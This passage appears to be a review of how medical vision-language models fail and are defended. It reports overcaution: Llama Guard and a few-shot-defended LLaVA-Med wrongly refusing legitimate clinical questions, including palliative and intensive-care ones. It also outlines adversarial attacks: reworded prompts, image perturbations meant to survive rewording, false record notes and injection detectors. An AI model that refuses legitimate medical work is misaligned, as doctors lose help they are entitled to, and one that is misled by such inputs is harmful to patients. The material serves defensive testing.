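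With two examples, the share of harmful requests that LLaVA-Med v1 answered fell from 72.6% to 17.9%, but its refusals of legitimate questions rose from 2.1% to 30.6%. The examples taught it to distinguish harmful from legitimate questions to some extent. If it had reached that 30.6% by refusing at random, it would still have answered about 51% of the harmful requests.

Using 16 examples reduced wrong refusals to 6.3%, but the model then answered 32.6% of the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues also mixed in examples of legitimate questions with helpful answers, which let them balance wrong refusals against harmful answers. The model refused more of everything when the refusal examples came last, and the defence barely worked when the helpful ones did. The newer LLaVA-Med v1.5 refused few legitimate questions in any setting, but it still answered more than 40% of the harmful ones.

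Without added defences, recent commercial models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) found explicit refusals in 0.06% of GPT-5.4's answers to open-ended text questions and none in Gemini 3 Flash's. A separate filter can block questions before they reach the model. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested filters on 1,100 dangerous medical requests and 1,000 harmless exam questions, all in text. Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6% of the dangerous requests and 7.4% of the harmless questions. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous requests.

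Wrong refusals affect some doctors more than others. Llama Guard blocked legitimate questions about easing breathing distress in dying patients and preventing dangerous sedation in intensive care. Doctors in these fields have to discuss lethal doses and loss of consciousness, so their ordinary questions share many words with dangerous ones. The filter also replaced useful replies with bare refusals. On its own, Llama-3.1-8B usually declined dangerous requests safely and offered appropriate guidance, and it scored 96.2 out of 100 for doing so. With Llama Guard in front of it, the score fell to 1.3.

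### How rare attacks turn most alarms into false ones

A filter with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of every 10,000 questions are attacks, and that a filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate questions. It catches 9.5 attacks on average and raises about 200 false alarms (2% of 9,990). The chance that a flagged question is an attack is

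9.5 / (9.5 + 199.8) = 4.5%.

Staff would have to review about 22 flagged questions to find one attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. At the same attack rate, Li and colleagues' results imply that 1.3% of Llama Guard's alarms would be real. For OpenAI's tool the share would be 19%, but it would miss more than half of the attacks.

A second filter could recheck whatever the first one flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made errors independently of it, about 69% of the questions flagged by both would be attacks, and the two filters together would still catch nine of the ten attacks. But both filters would probably misclassify some of the same unusual questions, so the improvement would be smaller.

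The 2% in this example may be optimistic for medicine. The filter in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) wrongly flagged between 3.1% and 13.7% of 1,000 harmless health questions for five of the models it protected. Harmless text that resembles an attack is even harder to classify correctly. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal state. The standard versions flagged 92% to 98% of harmless text formatted like an injection. Adding such text to the training data cut this to between 3% and 16% in applications the detectors had trained on.

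Detection rates may not carry over to a new setting either. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on data that AI agents read while working. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one detector caught 95.1% of injections on one benchmark and 2.1% on another. Its developers had trained it on more than a thousand inputs from the benchmark where it did well. A hospital would therefore need to test a filter on its own questions and records before relying on a published score.

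The share of alarms that are real would be much lower for paraphrases. If a filter based on embedding distance caught 4% of these attacks at the same 2% false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

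## Asking the same question several ways as a defence

A language model rewrites the doctor's question, for example five times, and the medical VLM answers each version for the same image. The system then returns the majority answer, or warns the doctor if the answers disagree. The hospital doesn't need to retrain the VLM or have access to its internals. Prompt normalisation instead asks every question in one fixed wording, so it fails whenever the VLM answers that wording incorrectly.

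This should work best against an attacker who relies on a rare bad wording, because the defence asks five new versions that the attacker did not choose. But the rewriter starts from the attacker's text, so an unusual term could carry over into all five. No published study seems to have tested such a vote on a medical VLM against wordings that an attacker searched for. The closest evidence comes from altered images, surgical questions and text-only classifiers.

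### What five votes can fix

Suppose that each answer to a yes/no question is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of five is right when at least three answers are right, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Each answer is right | The majority is right | All five agree | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 59% | 99.998% |
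| 60% | 68% | 9% | 88% |
| 40% | 32% | 9% | 12% |

Voting across paraphrases reinforces the answer the model already tends to give, even when that answer is wrong. A model with an average accuracy of 90% may still have only a 40% chance of correctly answering a question about a faint pneumothorax on a particular X-ray, and voting lowers that chance further.

The five answers are also not independent, because they all come from the same model looking at the same image. If the image encoder loses the thin line that marks a pneumothorax, every wording fails. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a shared fault like this makes all five answers wrong in 8% of cases. Voting removes nearly all the other errors, but accuracy rises only to 92%, compared with 99% if the errors were independent. About one unanimous answer in 11 is then wrong, rather than one in 59,000.

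Voting also can't correct a wrong answer that stays the same across wordings. In one of Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests on MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma-4B got 21.8% of questions wrong but changed its answer between wordings on only 15.6%. A vote over the same wordings would therefore leave at least 6.2% of questions wrong, even if it gave the right answer on every question where the model's answer changed.

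### Rewriting adversarial text once

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested a simpler defence that rewrites a text once before a model classifies it. They used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to detect spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and fake news. Two attacks used language models to rewrite these texts until the classifier no longer flagged them, with up to eight rounds of feedback. One attack used a separate model to analyse why the text had been flagged, while the other used only the rewriting model.

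Paraphrasing the successful adversarial texts stopped 14% to 40% of them in the two spam datasets, but only 0% to 10% of the hateful, toxic and fake ones. Sultana and colleagues suggest that language models tend to soften hateful text when they paraphrase it, which removes the words the classifier needs.

The attacks had often softened the text before the defence paraphrased it. In one example, the attack replaces an insult with "this person", so the classifier may be right to call the new version harmless. Some of the failures therefore come from attacks that removed the original meaning, which no paraphrase could have restored. The comparison with medical images is also loose, because a spam filter's evidence is the text itself, while rewording a question about an X-ray leaves the X-ray unchanged. The study still suggests that one paraphrase often fails to undo an attack.

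### PDA: paraphrases, sub-questions and a vote

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, use rewording to protect general-purpose models from altered images. PDA stands for Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation. An attacker usually adjusts the pixels until the model fails on one particular question. Xu and colleagues expect the altered image to lie close to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, so that a change in the question can tip the model back. The full method has three steps:

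1. A text-only helper, GPT-4.1-mini, writes five paraphrases of the question.
2. The helper splits each paraphrase into three simple questions about visible facts, such as an object's colour or position.
3. The model under attack answers all 15. The helper combines each set of three into one answer, and the majority of the five decides.

The helper never sees the image, so the altered pixels cannot mislead it directly.

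None of the tests was medical. VQA-v2 has questions about everyday photographs, ImageNet-D has computer-generated pictures of objects, and MS COCO was used to test image captioning. The main attack had full access to the model and could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Defence | VQA-v2, normal | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, normal | ImageNet-D, attacked |
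|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| Ten paraphrases and a vote (SemanticSmooth) | 85.0% | 45.2% | 63.8% | 27.6% |
| Adversarially trained image encoder (FARE) | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

PDA raised accuracy under attack by 31 points on VQA-v2 and 32 on ImageNet-D. The score for how well captions match the reference descriptions rose only slightly, from 0.753 to 0.774. On ImageNet-D, PDA also raised accuracy by 13 points when there was no attack, so it corrects ordinary mistakes too.

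Paraphrasing and voting alone, as in SemanticSmooth, gained less than three points under attack. Most of PDA's benefit must therefore come from something else, such as the sub-questions or the way the helper combines the answers.

A lighter version of PDA, which omits the sub-questions, raised accuracy under attack from 27% to 57% on ImageNet-D, but its rewordings are not strict paraphrases. For example, it turns a choice between "jeans" and "t shirt" into one between "leg area" and "chest area". The two choices are equivalent for a person wearing both, but not for jeans folded on a shelf. A medical version might turn "Is there a pneumothorax?" into "Is there air outside the lung?", but the answer to the second question could be "yes" because of air under the skin.

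Defences that needed less computation came fairly close to the full method. Saving the altered picture as a compressed JPEG raised accuracy to 68% on VQA-v2 and 51% on ImageNet-D, and adding PDA raised it to 77% and 61%. Compression might blur the fine lines that matter in an X-ray, which these tests could not show.

### What PDA costs and how it can fail

The full method took 15.5 seconds per image on ImageNet-D and the lighter versions took 5.5 to 10.5 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence. Using more paraphrases brought little benefit. In one version, LLaVA's accuracy under attack was 49% with three paraphrases, 53% with five and 52% with nine. Errors shared across paraphrases would explain this, because a few wordings would be enough to find the model's usual answer and more votes would only repeat it.

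The choice of helper matters more. On attacked VQA-v2 images, another model, Ovis2, was 88% accurate with no defence, 61% with Llama-3.1-8B as the helper, and 89% with Qwen2.5-14B. A hospital that keeps its questions on its own computers would need a helper small enough to run there, and a poor choice could make the system less accurate than it would be with no defence.

Xu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which optimise the image over many possible paraphrases, sub-questions or both. The most damaging ones lowered PDA's accuracy from 57% to 53% on ImageNet-D and from 75% to 70% on VQA-v2. These losses are small, but the attacks may have been weak. On VQA-v2, the attack optimised over both paraphrases and sub-questions did less damage than those optimised over only one, leaving accuracy at 74%. A well-optimised attack with more knowledge of the defence should do at least as much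 damage.

PDA also helped commercial models on images altered to fool LLaVA. GPT-5's accuracy on VQA-v2 rose from 81% to 90%. The comparison does not include these models' scores on unaltered images, so some of the gain may again come from correcting ordinary errors.

### An image attack built to survive rewording

Medical VLMs would benefit from a defence against altered images. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* shows that an attacker who knows only the scores a model gives to possible next tokens can alter an image to change the model's answers. However, PDA relies on an altered image losing some of its effect when the question changes, and attackers can train an image to keep its effect.

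Some attacks optimise an image against many prompts at once. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) introduced one such attack, CroPA, for general-purpose models. Its average success rate rose from 63% when the image was optimised against one prompt to 81% with 100 prompts. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) confirms that more prompts help but finds that the gains soon level off. According to *CroPA++*, the attack is also sensitive to its starting point, needs a lot of computing power and carries over poorly from one image to another.

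Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *SPARTA*, adapted the idea to medical VLMs. Their attack changes the image's frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that add up to the picture. It also learns a piece of text that works against the image. In outline, it solves

max over δ, min over t, of L(x + δ, t, y),

where δ is the change to the image x, t is the learned text, y is the correct answer and L is the model's loss. The text tries to bring back the right answer, and the image has to mislead the model anyway. Across three medical VLMs and four datasets, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the baseline. Most of the danger was therefore there before the new method added its five points.

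An attack like this weakens the case for PDA because it makes different wordings share errors. Suppose it makes 67% of answers wrong, so that each wording is right 33% of the time. If the errors were independent and equally likely for every image, a majority vote of five would be right only 20% of the time, which is worse than asking once. A spread of errors that suited the defender better could raise this to at most 55%, because each correct majority needs at least three right answers out of five.

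Nobody seems to have tested PDA against SPARTA. The closest evidence comes from adaptive attacks on PDA, which also optimise the image over many wordings, and PDA mostly withstood them. However, those attacks used everyday images and averaged over paraphrases without learning a text that counteracts the attack. An image prepared for whole questions might also fail against PDA's sub-questions. Testing PDA against SPARTA on X-rays would show whether it does.

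### Sub-questions about medical images

Splitting a question helps only if the model can answer the parts. Liu, Zhao and Yue (2026) tested this without any attack in *Measuring and Improving Complex-Atomic Answer Consistency in Endoscopic VQA*, using images from inside the digestive tract. They asked 11 models compound questions, such as where an instrument is and what type it is, then asked about each part separately.

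MedGemma-4B answered 35.4% of the compound questions correctly but only 29.1% of the separate parts, even though a compound answer had to get every part right. When its compound answer was right, it got at least one of the separate parts wrong 51.8% of the time, compared with 22.1% for GPT-5.5. Qwen3-VL-8B did better on the parts (67.3%) than on the compound questions (55.1%). Sub-questions could therefore improve the evidence for a vote with Qwen3-VL-8B but worsen it with MedGemma-4B.

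Liu and colleagues also had four models revise their answers to compound questions using their own answers to the component questions. This made the two sets of answers more consistent with each other but changed accuracy on the compound questions only modestly. Letting the models decline to answer when the two conflicted improved accuracy on the questions they did answer.

### Flagging unreliable answers in surgery

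A system can also treat disagreement between its answers as a warning. Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust the Answer*, studied this with 2,754 image-question pairs from kidney surgery videos. They rewrote each of the dataset's 35 questions once and checked by hand that the intent stayed the same. For example, "Where is clip applier located?" became "Where is the clip applier currently positioned within the surgical field?"

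Their warning score does not compare answers to different wordings. It asks one wording 20 times with random variation switched on and measures how alike the answers are. If S_ij is the similarity of answers i and j, and n is the number of answers, the basic score is

u = −(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_(j≠i) e^(S_ij/τ),

where τ sets the scale. The score falls as the answers become more alike. The trouble is that 20 similar answers can all miss the point. One model, asked where a pair of forceps was, described what the forceps were doing. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace S_ij with w_i · S_ij · w_j, where the weight w_i is higher if answer i addresses the question. They tried several ways of setting the weights, including embeddings and a model that checks entailment.

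The table shows the results on the reworded questions. Word overlap measures how closely an answer matches the reference answer, and AUROC measures how well right answers are separated from wrong ones.

| Model | Word overlap, original / reworded | AUROC, basic score | AUROC, embedding weights | AUROC, entailment weights | Correct flags, entailment weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 44% / 34% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 96% |
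| MedGemma-4B | 23% / 27% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39% / 33% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 93% |
| PitVQA | 78% / 47% | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 64% |
| SurgicalGPT | 59% / 44% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 84% |

Rewording the questions did the most harm to PitVQA and SurgicalGPT, the two models the researchers had trained on the original questions. Embedding weights improved the warning score for four of the five models, though by only 0.02 to 0.05 for three, and made it useless for SurgicalGPT.

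Carlini and colleagues recommend using entailment weights to decide which answers to flag because the decisions were right up to 98% of the time, but that figure is misleading. With MedGemma, the same score ranked answers no better than chance (0.51), so it can have been right 98% of the time only if nearly all the answers fell into one class. The low word overlap suggests that nearly all the answers counted as wrong and the score flagged nearly all of them. On the original wordings, where almost all of PitVQA's answers were right, the decisions were correct 1% of the time. If the score flags nearly every answer, surgeons can't use it to tell which ones are wrong.

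The published formula would produce this result. The weights of the 20 answers add up to 1, so each product of two weights is around 1/400, and multiplying by it shrinks the similarities almost to zero. With τ = 1, even 20 identical answers would score about −2.95, well above the cut-off of −3.5 for raising a flag. The researchers' examples include scores as low as −3.81, so they may have scaled the weights differently in practice. They acknowledge that one rewording per question captures little of how people talk in an operating room.

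### Why agreement does not prove an answer right

Sadanandan and Behzadan's image-removal study used six wordings of each PadChest question, the original and five paraphrases. It gives enough detail to calculate how often the answer was right when all six wordings produced the same one.

| Model | Questions with the same answer to all six wordings | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
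| MedGemma-4B | 158 of 861 | 51% |
| MedGemma-4B, targeted adapter | 486 of 861 | 96% |
| MedGemma-4B, full adapter | 656 of 861 | 44% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 721 of 732 | 83% |

The questions in this set are unusual, and their wording may give away some of the answers. Even so, unanimous answers were right 96% of the time for one version of MedGemma and 44% for another. A hospital can't know how reliable its own model's unanimous answers are until it has compared them with confirmed diagnoses.

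Asking a question several ways cannot add independent evidence if the model disregards the image. LLaVA-Rad would have triggered a disagreement warning on only 11 of the 732 questions. It answered each of the other 721 the same way under every wording, but about 126 of those answers were wrong, and all 721 stayed the same when the researchers removed the X-ray. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that SlideChat was about as accurate without the tissue slide as with it.

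A filter that removed uncertain answers would also tend to keep the ones that didn't depend on the X-ray. Across the models tested on PadChest, answers that stayed the same when the question was reworded or the image was removed had lower entropy on average than answers that depended on the image and varied with the wording.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, among text-only models with similar benchmark scores, those that applied medical concepts more consistently also repeated known medical errors more often. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where these errors would occur, so the result is more useful for choosing between models than for judging an individual answer.

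Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement because opposite answers to strict paraphrases can't both be right. It gives the doctor a reason to look again whether or not anyone is attacking the system. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend adding one run without the image, which takes less computation than another round of paraphrases. If the answer stays the same, agreement between wordings should count for less, although this doesn't prove that the model ignored the X-ray.

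## Protecting a hospital system

Retraining, screening and voting each protect a single question or a single model. In a hospital, software builds the prompt from several pieces, which different people control. A defence that covers only the doctor's question leaves the other pieces unprotected.

Such systems are close to clinical use. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Breakthrough status to at least two AI systems that draft chest X-ray reports, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The status helps with development and review but does not permit a company to sell the product. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September, no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

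### Following one question through the system

Suppose an emergency doctor has just put a catheter into a large vein near a patient's collarbone, which can puncture the lung. She orders a chest X-ray and types "any PTX post line?" into the hospital's AI assistant. The assistant puts her question into the vendor's template, adds text from the patient's record and sends it all to a medical VLM with the X-ray. The image shows a small pneumothorax (PTX), but the model answers "No". A radiologist with a long queue sees that answer beside the image.

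| Step | Change by accident | Change on purpose | Possible harm | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's template | An engineer tidies up the instructions | An insider or intruder edits them | Many patients get the same kind of wrong answer | A second person approves each edit, and the vendor retests the system |
| Doctor's question | The doctor uses shorthand or an unlucky phrase | A malicious browser extension rewords it | The model misses one patient's pneumothorax | The assistant asks the question several ways and shows the doctor what it sent |
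| Record text | Someone files another patient's report | Someone with access edits a note | The model repeats the false note | The assistant also asks without the record text |
| Model | An update changes how the model responds to a wording that used to work | An intruder replaces the model | Earlier test results no longer apply | The hospital fixes the model version and retests after updates |
| Radiologist | The display shortens "no large pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax" | An intruder alters the displayed answer | The patient goes home untreated | The radiologist reads the X-ray before seeing the answer |

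Research on these attacks describes experiments and seems to contain no documented incident of someone deliberately rewording a question to mislead a clinical system. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because staff would probably record such an attack as an ordinary model error. For now, accidents are the better-supported reason to introduce these controls.

### One template, many patients

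Unlike a doctor's shorthand, which affects one patient, the template affects every patient whose question passes through it. Suppose a vendor changes "State whether the finding is present" to "State whether there is evidence of the finding", and this lowers every margin for pneumothorax by 0.5. Suppose also that the hospitals sharing this template ask about pneumothorax 2,000 times a day, and that 200 of the X-rays show one.

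If 4% of those 200 X-rays had margins between 0 and 0.5, the model now misses eight more pneumothoraces a day. If 0.5% of the other 1,800 X-rays had margins in the same range, it also raises nine fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so a vendor that monitors only accuracy would not notice the extra misses. Asking each question several ways might not reveal them either, because every version passes through the same template.

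The wording of a shared instruction changed how often false text misled GPT-5.5 in a small experiment. For their August 2026 benchmark, *MC-CXR*, Lee and colleagues added a false preliminary note to each of 73 chest X-rays that the model had read correctly. The model then misread 56 with the usual instruction, 55 with one that called the image the primary evidence, and 30 with one that told it to prefer the image whenever the text disagreed. The last two instructions would look similar to most readers, so a vendor can't judge the effect of a template edit just by reading it.

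The vendor should therefore treat the template like safety-critical code. It can release an edit to one hospital first, keep the old version ready to restore, and log who changed what. A hospital can check for tampering by using the template's cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character.

### What the patient's record adds

A false note can override the image, and *MC-CXR* shows that some parts of the record are riskier than others. Lee and colleagues used 240 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each one, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding, chose a plausible wrong one and prepared true and misleading versions of the surrounding information. The table shows how often each version turned a correct answer into a wrong one, averaged over ten models.

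| Added information | True version | Misleading version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the X-ray | 31.3% | 45.6% | 14.3 points |
| Report on an earlier X-ray | 28.1% | 60.9% | 32.8 points |
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% | 64.8 points |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 6.5 points |
| Arrow drawn on the image | 42.4% | 61.7% | 19.3 points |

Even true information overturned many correct answers. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models were right only 8% to 36% of the time when given the images alone. The difference between the two versions' rates is therefore a better measure of the harm from misleading content than the misleading version's rate alone.

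The preliminary note is a partial exception. Its true version came from the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, so it practically gave the model the answer. But the misleading note did the most damage, and it is the kind of text a report-drafting AI would add to a record. If an earlier draft wrongly states that the lungs are clear, the assistant may repeat the error, and the radiologist then sees two matching answers that are not independent.

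Leaving out the record would also lower accuracy. GPT-5.5 was right on 30.4% of the X-rays when given only the image, 41.2% with the true earlier report and 15.4% with the misleading one. On these figures, adding earlier reports improves average accuracy unless more than about 42% of them are misleading. Very few hospitals could have that many misleading reports, although the model's low accuracy makes the exact threshold uncertain.

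A better control is to ask the model the question with and without the record text and show the radiologist both answers when they differ. Some differences will be legitimate, since the record may contain information that the image lacks. The system should also run a check that needs no AI, confirming that every report belongs to the right patient before it reaches the model.

### How much the radiologist catches

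*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives some idea of how often a human reviewer catches an AI's mistake. In its trial, readers diagnosed tissue samples with and without AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the reader's diagnosis matched the AI's in 93 of those. Human review therefore corrected at most 27 of these errors, or 22.5%.

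Many of these cases were hard for people too, since in 81 of the 93 matching cases the diagnosis had also been wrong without the AI. But an adversarial paraphrase could make a model fail on a case that the doctor finds easy, so the cases that readers got right on their own are more relevant. There were between 12 and 39 such cases among the AI's errors, and in 12 of them, or at least 31%, the reader switched to the AI's wrong answer. Some of these readers might have changed their minds on a second reading anyway. The assistance also had a large benefit, since 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right.

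*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier mammography experiment in which people followed wrong advice more often. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggested BI-RADS categories that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience protected the radiologists only partly. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict the error rate in a real clinic.

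Reading the X-ray before seeing the AI's answer may help, but it doesn't remove the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, the AI's estimate affected the final assessment almost as much as participants' own first estimates. Its influence grew when time was short, which is when a hospital most wants an assistant's help. Clinicians' confidence is also not a reliable sign of whether the AI has misled them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not reflect whether the AI was right.

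The radiologist in the scenario should therefore record a reading before seeing the assistant's answer and explain any later change. This takes time, so a hospital might require it only for dangerous findings such as pneumothorax. The hospital could also use these records to measure how often radiologists abandon a correct reading because of the assistant's answer.

### What European rules require

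The EU's AI Act covers wording problems only in general terms. *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. The systems must also resist unauthorised attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including, where appropriate, through measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

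The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's rules on consistency and errors apply when a doctor's wording accidentally causes a model error, and its cybersecurity rules apply when an attacker paraphrases a prompt to cause one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes accidental from adversarial changes to a model's input. The model may receive the same words in both cases, so one test can provide evidence for both requirements.

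Article 15 requires vendors to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't mention reworded prompts or set a maximum flip rate. It leaves the development of benchmarks and measurement methods to the Commission and its partners, so a future standard could address both.

These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as certain systems for employment and credit. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* places AI-enabled medical devices in this second group, so an X-ray assistant that counts as a high-risk device must meet the requirements from 2 August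 2028.

Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a hospital assistant's model might count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether rewording a template would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which could matter for public hospitals. Europe's existing medical device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

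### What American guidance covers

The FDA's broadest guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation", and the agency's guidance agenda puts the final version on its B-list. A final guidance from August 2025 covers planned updates. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that a manufacturer can agree a plan for certain changes with the FDA and then make them without a new application each time. A vendor could propose template edits as one type of planned change and include paraphrase tests in the plan.

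The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. According to the FDA's page for the paper, it is not guidance and sets no expectations for the evidence that companies submit. It had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Some of the FDA's ideas would suit the problem of reworded prompts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a proposal to assess the whole device as users will encounter it, including its prompts, and to test whether it performs consistently across the conditions of actual use. The proposal also includes repeating benchmark tests after changes to the model or the system around it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is considering several ways to control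 changes, from keeping internal records to seeking FDA authorisation first. Neither summary mentions tests with reworded prompts.

US law separately requires makers of connected medical devices to have a plan for finding and fixing cybersecurity weaknesses, and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends threat modelling and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. A vendor could include adversarial paraphrases in both, but the guidance is not binding, so it does not oblige a vendor to test them.

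### A test protocol

No test is required, so hospitals and vendors have to agree on one themselves. The numbers below are suggested starting points, not an established standard. The hospital should set its pass marks before it sees any results.

1. **Test the complete system.** Record the model version, the template, the image settings and the rules for adding record text. A test of the model alone could miss faults in the other parts.

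2. **Collect confirmed cases.** For each finding, use 300 X-rays that show it and 300 that do not, preferably from the hospital's own patients. If the model makes no errors on 300 X-rays, its true error rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). With 100 X-rays, the same result would only support a limit of about 3%.

3. **Check the paraphrases.** Prepare 20 for each finding, half of them from questions that doctors have really typed. Three clinicians compare each one with the original without seeing the model's answers, and only those that all three accept stay in the test. Keep some paraphrases secret so that the vendor can't train on them. An outside organisation could hold these, an idea that the FDA also raises, according to Wilson Sonsini.

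4. **Measure flips and margins.** For every X-ray, ask each paraphrase once and the original question twice, to allow for ordinary variation between runs. Report both flip rates, the average change in margin, and the missed findings and false alarms for each wording. If the service hides its probabilities, the share of "yes" answers over many repeats gives a rough substitute for the margin. Ten findings require 132,000 answers, or about 23 hours at the speed of Sadanandan and Behzadan's MedGemma-4B set-up.

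5. **Check that the image matters.** Repeat a sample of questions with a blank image, with another patient's X-ray that has the same correct answer, and with one that has the opposite answer. Run these checks with and without the record text.

6. **Search for bad wordings.** Choose 100 X-rays per finding that the system reads correctly. Let another AI try up to 50 rewordings of each question, with access only to the system's replies and knowledge of any defences. Clinicians then check every successful rewording. If they reject one, the search resumes with its remaining attempts, because stopping there could hide a real failure. Report the success rate after 1, 5, 20 and 50 attempts, and compare it with asking the original question 50 times.

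7. **Judge the worst wording.** A pass mark for pneumothorax could allow at most one extra missed case per 100 under any approved wording. The worst of 20 wordings will look bad partly by chance, so test it again on new X-rays before rejecting the system. This second test should also use enough X-rays to detect a difference of one percentage point, which may take more than 300.

8. **Repeat the tests after every update.** This includes changes to the template and the rules for adding record text. Compare the old and new answers for each X-ray, not just the overall accuracy. The new version can then run on live cases without affecting care, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, before doctors see its answers.

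A hospital that rents its model also needs scheduled tests, because the provider may change the model without notice. When Lee and colleagues reran GPT-5.5 with the same instruction and the same false notes, 8 of 73 answers differed from the first run. The service did not identify the exact model version, so they could not tell whether an update or ordinary variation was responsible. Running the same 500 questions every week would help separate the two, provided the hospital first measures how many answers change between two runs on the same day.
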